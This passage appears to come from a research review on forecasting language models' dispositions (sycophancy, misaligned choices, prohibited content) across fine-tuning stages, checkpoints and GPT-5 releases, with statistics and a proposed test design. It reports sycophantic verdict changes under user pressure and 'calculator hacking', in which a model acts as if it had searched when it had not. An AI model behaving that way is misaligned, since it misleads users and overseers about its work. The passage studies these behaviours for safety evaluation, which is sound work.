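The model's earlier behavior was the least useful of the four predictors. Used alone, the behavior's rate before training gave an AUROC of 0.41, so models that already showed a behavior more often were, if anything, less likely to show a significant increase. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the scoring, which measures the increase over the starting rate, so a model that starts with a higher rate has less room to increase.

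An earlier trait score can still help predict how strong a trait will be after fine-tuning, even when it doesn't predict how much the trait will change. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's sycophancy rate from 10% to 12% and another's from 2% to 8%. The model that started higher is still more sycophantic afterward, although its rate rose less. A developer choosing a model for release needs to forecast the final level, while one worried about a side effect needs to forecast the change.

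The training data predicted the change in behavior better than the model did. An LLM's rating of how strongly a dataset pushed toward misbehavior in general correlated at 0.79 with the number of different behaviors the dataset increased. In GPT-4.1, a dataset written to teach one bad behavior raised that behavior most, but also raised others. The LLM's ratings of the general push and the push toward a specific trait correlated at 0.97, so the study can't separate the effect of broadly bad data from that of data aimed at one trait.

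The evidence covers only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and the multiple-choice questions are a rough substitute for behavior in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining examples usually chose fewer misaligned options. But in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

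A forecast also has to allow for training to change different traits by different amounts, or in opposite directions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much assigned attributes, such as gender, changed models' answers before and after training. In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. In six of seven model pairs, separate estimates for each combination predicted the results on new questions better than one multiplier for all combinations.

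### From a checkpoint to the finished model

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* includes the broadest test of whether earlier checkpoints predict later behavior. The test used 240 short moral stories, including one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai showed each model a story and inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it. A user then disagreed with the verdict or, for comparison, made a neutral remark.

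We can try to forecast how often the finished model will give in on average, and on which stories. If we forecast that the average will stay the same as the base model's, the typical error is 0.11, the median change between base and finished models. Two of the base models, Apertus at 0.10 and OLMo 3 at 0.54, differed by much more than that. A base model's average therefore probably helps predict the finished model's, although the study doesn't report how well the ranking of the base models predicts the ranking of the finished ones.

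The particular stories were much harder to predict from the base model. The researchers calculated how much an earlier checkpoint's pattern of giving in improved a prediction of the finished model's pattern:

gain = 1 − squared error with the pattern / squared error without it

The comparison without the pattern still used the checkpoint's verdicts when the user applied no pressure, so stories on which its verdicts varied anyway couldn't inflate the result. Across 29 model lines, the median gain from the base model was 0.03. Where several assistants shared a base model, an assistant's own DPO checkpoint gave a gain of 0.85 to 0.98 when the user stated an opposing opinion. The best result from another assistant trained on the same base was 0.44.

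Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant are fine-tunes of the same Llama 3.1 base, but they responded very differently to disagreement in the peanut story. It raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant. Testing one fine-tune is therefore a poor way to find the weaknesses of another.

The high figures for DPO need some qualification because in most lines little changed after DPO, so the forecast had little change to predict. The calculation also used the finished model's results on four fifths of the stories to set the weights for predicting the rest, and those results aren't available until the model is finished.

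Another analysis avoids the second problem. For the 70-billion-weight Tülu 3, the researchers picked the 20% of stories on which the DPO checkpoint was most sensitive to pressure. Of these, 90% were also among the finished model's most sensitive 20%. The overlap was 50% when the list came from a related assistant, and would be 20% by chance. A safety tester with limited time could use the DPO checkpoint to decide which prompts to examine first.

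The base model's activations improved the prediction somewhat beyond what its behavior alone allowed, by 0.07 in the smaller OLMo 3 and by 0.17 to 0.18 in the larger one. Some of what later shapes a model's weak points may exist in the base model before it appears in the model's behavior.

Training without SFT gave a different result. Five versions of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and for these the base model's pattern gave gains of 0.33 to 0.94, averaged over several kinds of pressure. How far ahead one can forecast seems to depend on how much the intervening training changes the model.

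Research on memorization suggests that an early measurement may be more reliable when it finds a behavior than when it doesn't. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tested partly trained models to predict which passages the finished model would memorize. Passages that an early checkpoint had memorized usually stayed memorized, but the model later memorized many others. Sycophancy could work the same way, but the pretraining checkpoints shared so little of their pattern with the finished model that even sycophancy found early is a doubtful predictor of later sycophancy.

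### From one release to the next

OpenAI has published the most useful evidence on forecasting how a new release will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. An LLM judge measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in the new replies, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts. After the release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

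The simulation was compared with a simple "no change" forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehavior would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. This forecast matters most for stability because it uses only the older model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66), even though it ran the new model itself.

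The simulation was more useful for kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed. It was more accurate than the simple forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of changes of at least that size in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven.

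The published rates also give a measure of ipsative stability, or how far a model's misbehaviors keep the same order across releases when ranked by rate. For nine kinds of prohibited content, the rank correlation was 0.83 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, 0.93 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 0.92 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, it was 0.77.

Much of that agreement probably comes from what users ask for. If people ask for sexual content far more often than for extremist material, almost any assistant will produce more sexual content, so the high correlations are partly another case of the shared profile. The rates changed much more than their order did. Hateful content went from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 38, then 18, then 39. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of two or three each time.

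The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

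The rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt. A forecast for "GPT-5.4" should therefore include the weeks it covers.

All four models belong to one series, and GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects. A forecast of no change would probably be less accurate between models that differ more, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

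Skills are easier to forecast across releases, at least given a few results from the new model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from those of older models. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one of its own scores as input and 2.4 points with ten. The same method could work for dispositions, but only if scores on different tests are correlated across models. Tests of sycophancy correlate only weakly with each other, which suggests that the method would need more results from each new model than it does for skills.

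### Designing a better test

No one appears to have measured a disposition in many models at an early checkpoint, published a forecast of each model's later level and then checked the forecasts. Huang and Cai have much of the data for such a test, but they studied patterns across stories more closely than the order of the models.

A good test would start with several narrow behaviors and measure each one repeatedly, in more than one prompt format and, where possible, with reasoning on and off, since reasoning can mask a change. The researchers would publish their forecasts, with margins of error, before testing the later models. They would then compare the forecasts with some simple alternatives:

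- the model's earlier score, unchanged
- the average later score of other models
- the model's earlier score plus the average change in other models
- the score of a relative, such as another fine-tune of the same base model
- a forecast from the training data alone

The first two are harder to beat than they look. Suppose the models' scores have the same average and the same standard deviation, s, at both times, and that the earlier and later scores correlate at r. The typical errors are then

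- average of other models: s
- no change: s · √(2(1 − r))
- best forecast from the earlier score: s · √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.6, which would be ordinary for adults' personality traits, giving every model the average produces an error of 1.00s, assuming no change produces 0.89s, and regressing each earlier score toward the average produces 0.80s. Even the best use of the earlier test reduces the error by only a fifth. If r is below 0.5, assuming no change is worse than giving every model the average.

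Baselines need to be checked as carefully as forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues discovered that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 268. Correcting the error raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the "no change" forecast from 0.20 to 0.66.

The hardest problem is the small number of models. With 30 unrelated model lines and an observed r of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.79, so researchers couldn't tell whether predicting that each model will keep its earlier score beats predicting the average for every model. Settling that would take about 190 lines, far more than developers have released with checkpoints. Forecasting behavior on individual prompts provides many more outcomes per model, but it only predicts where a particular model will misbehave, not how its character compares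 with that of other models.
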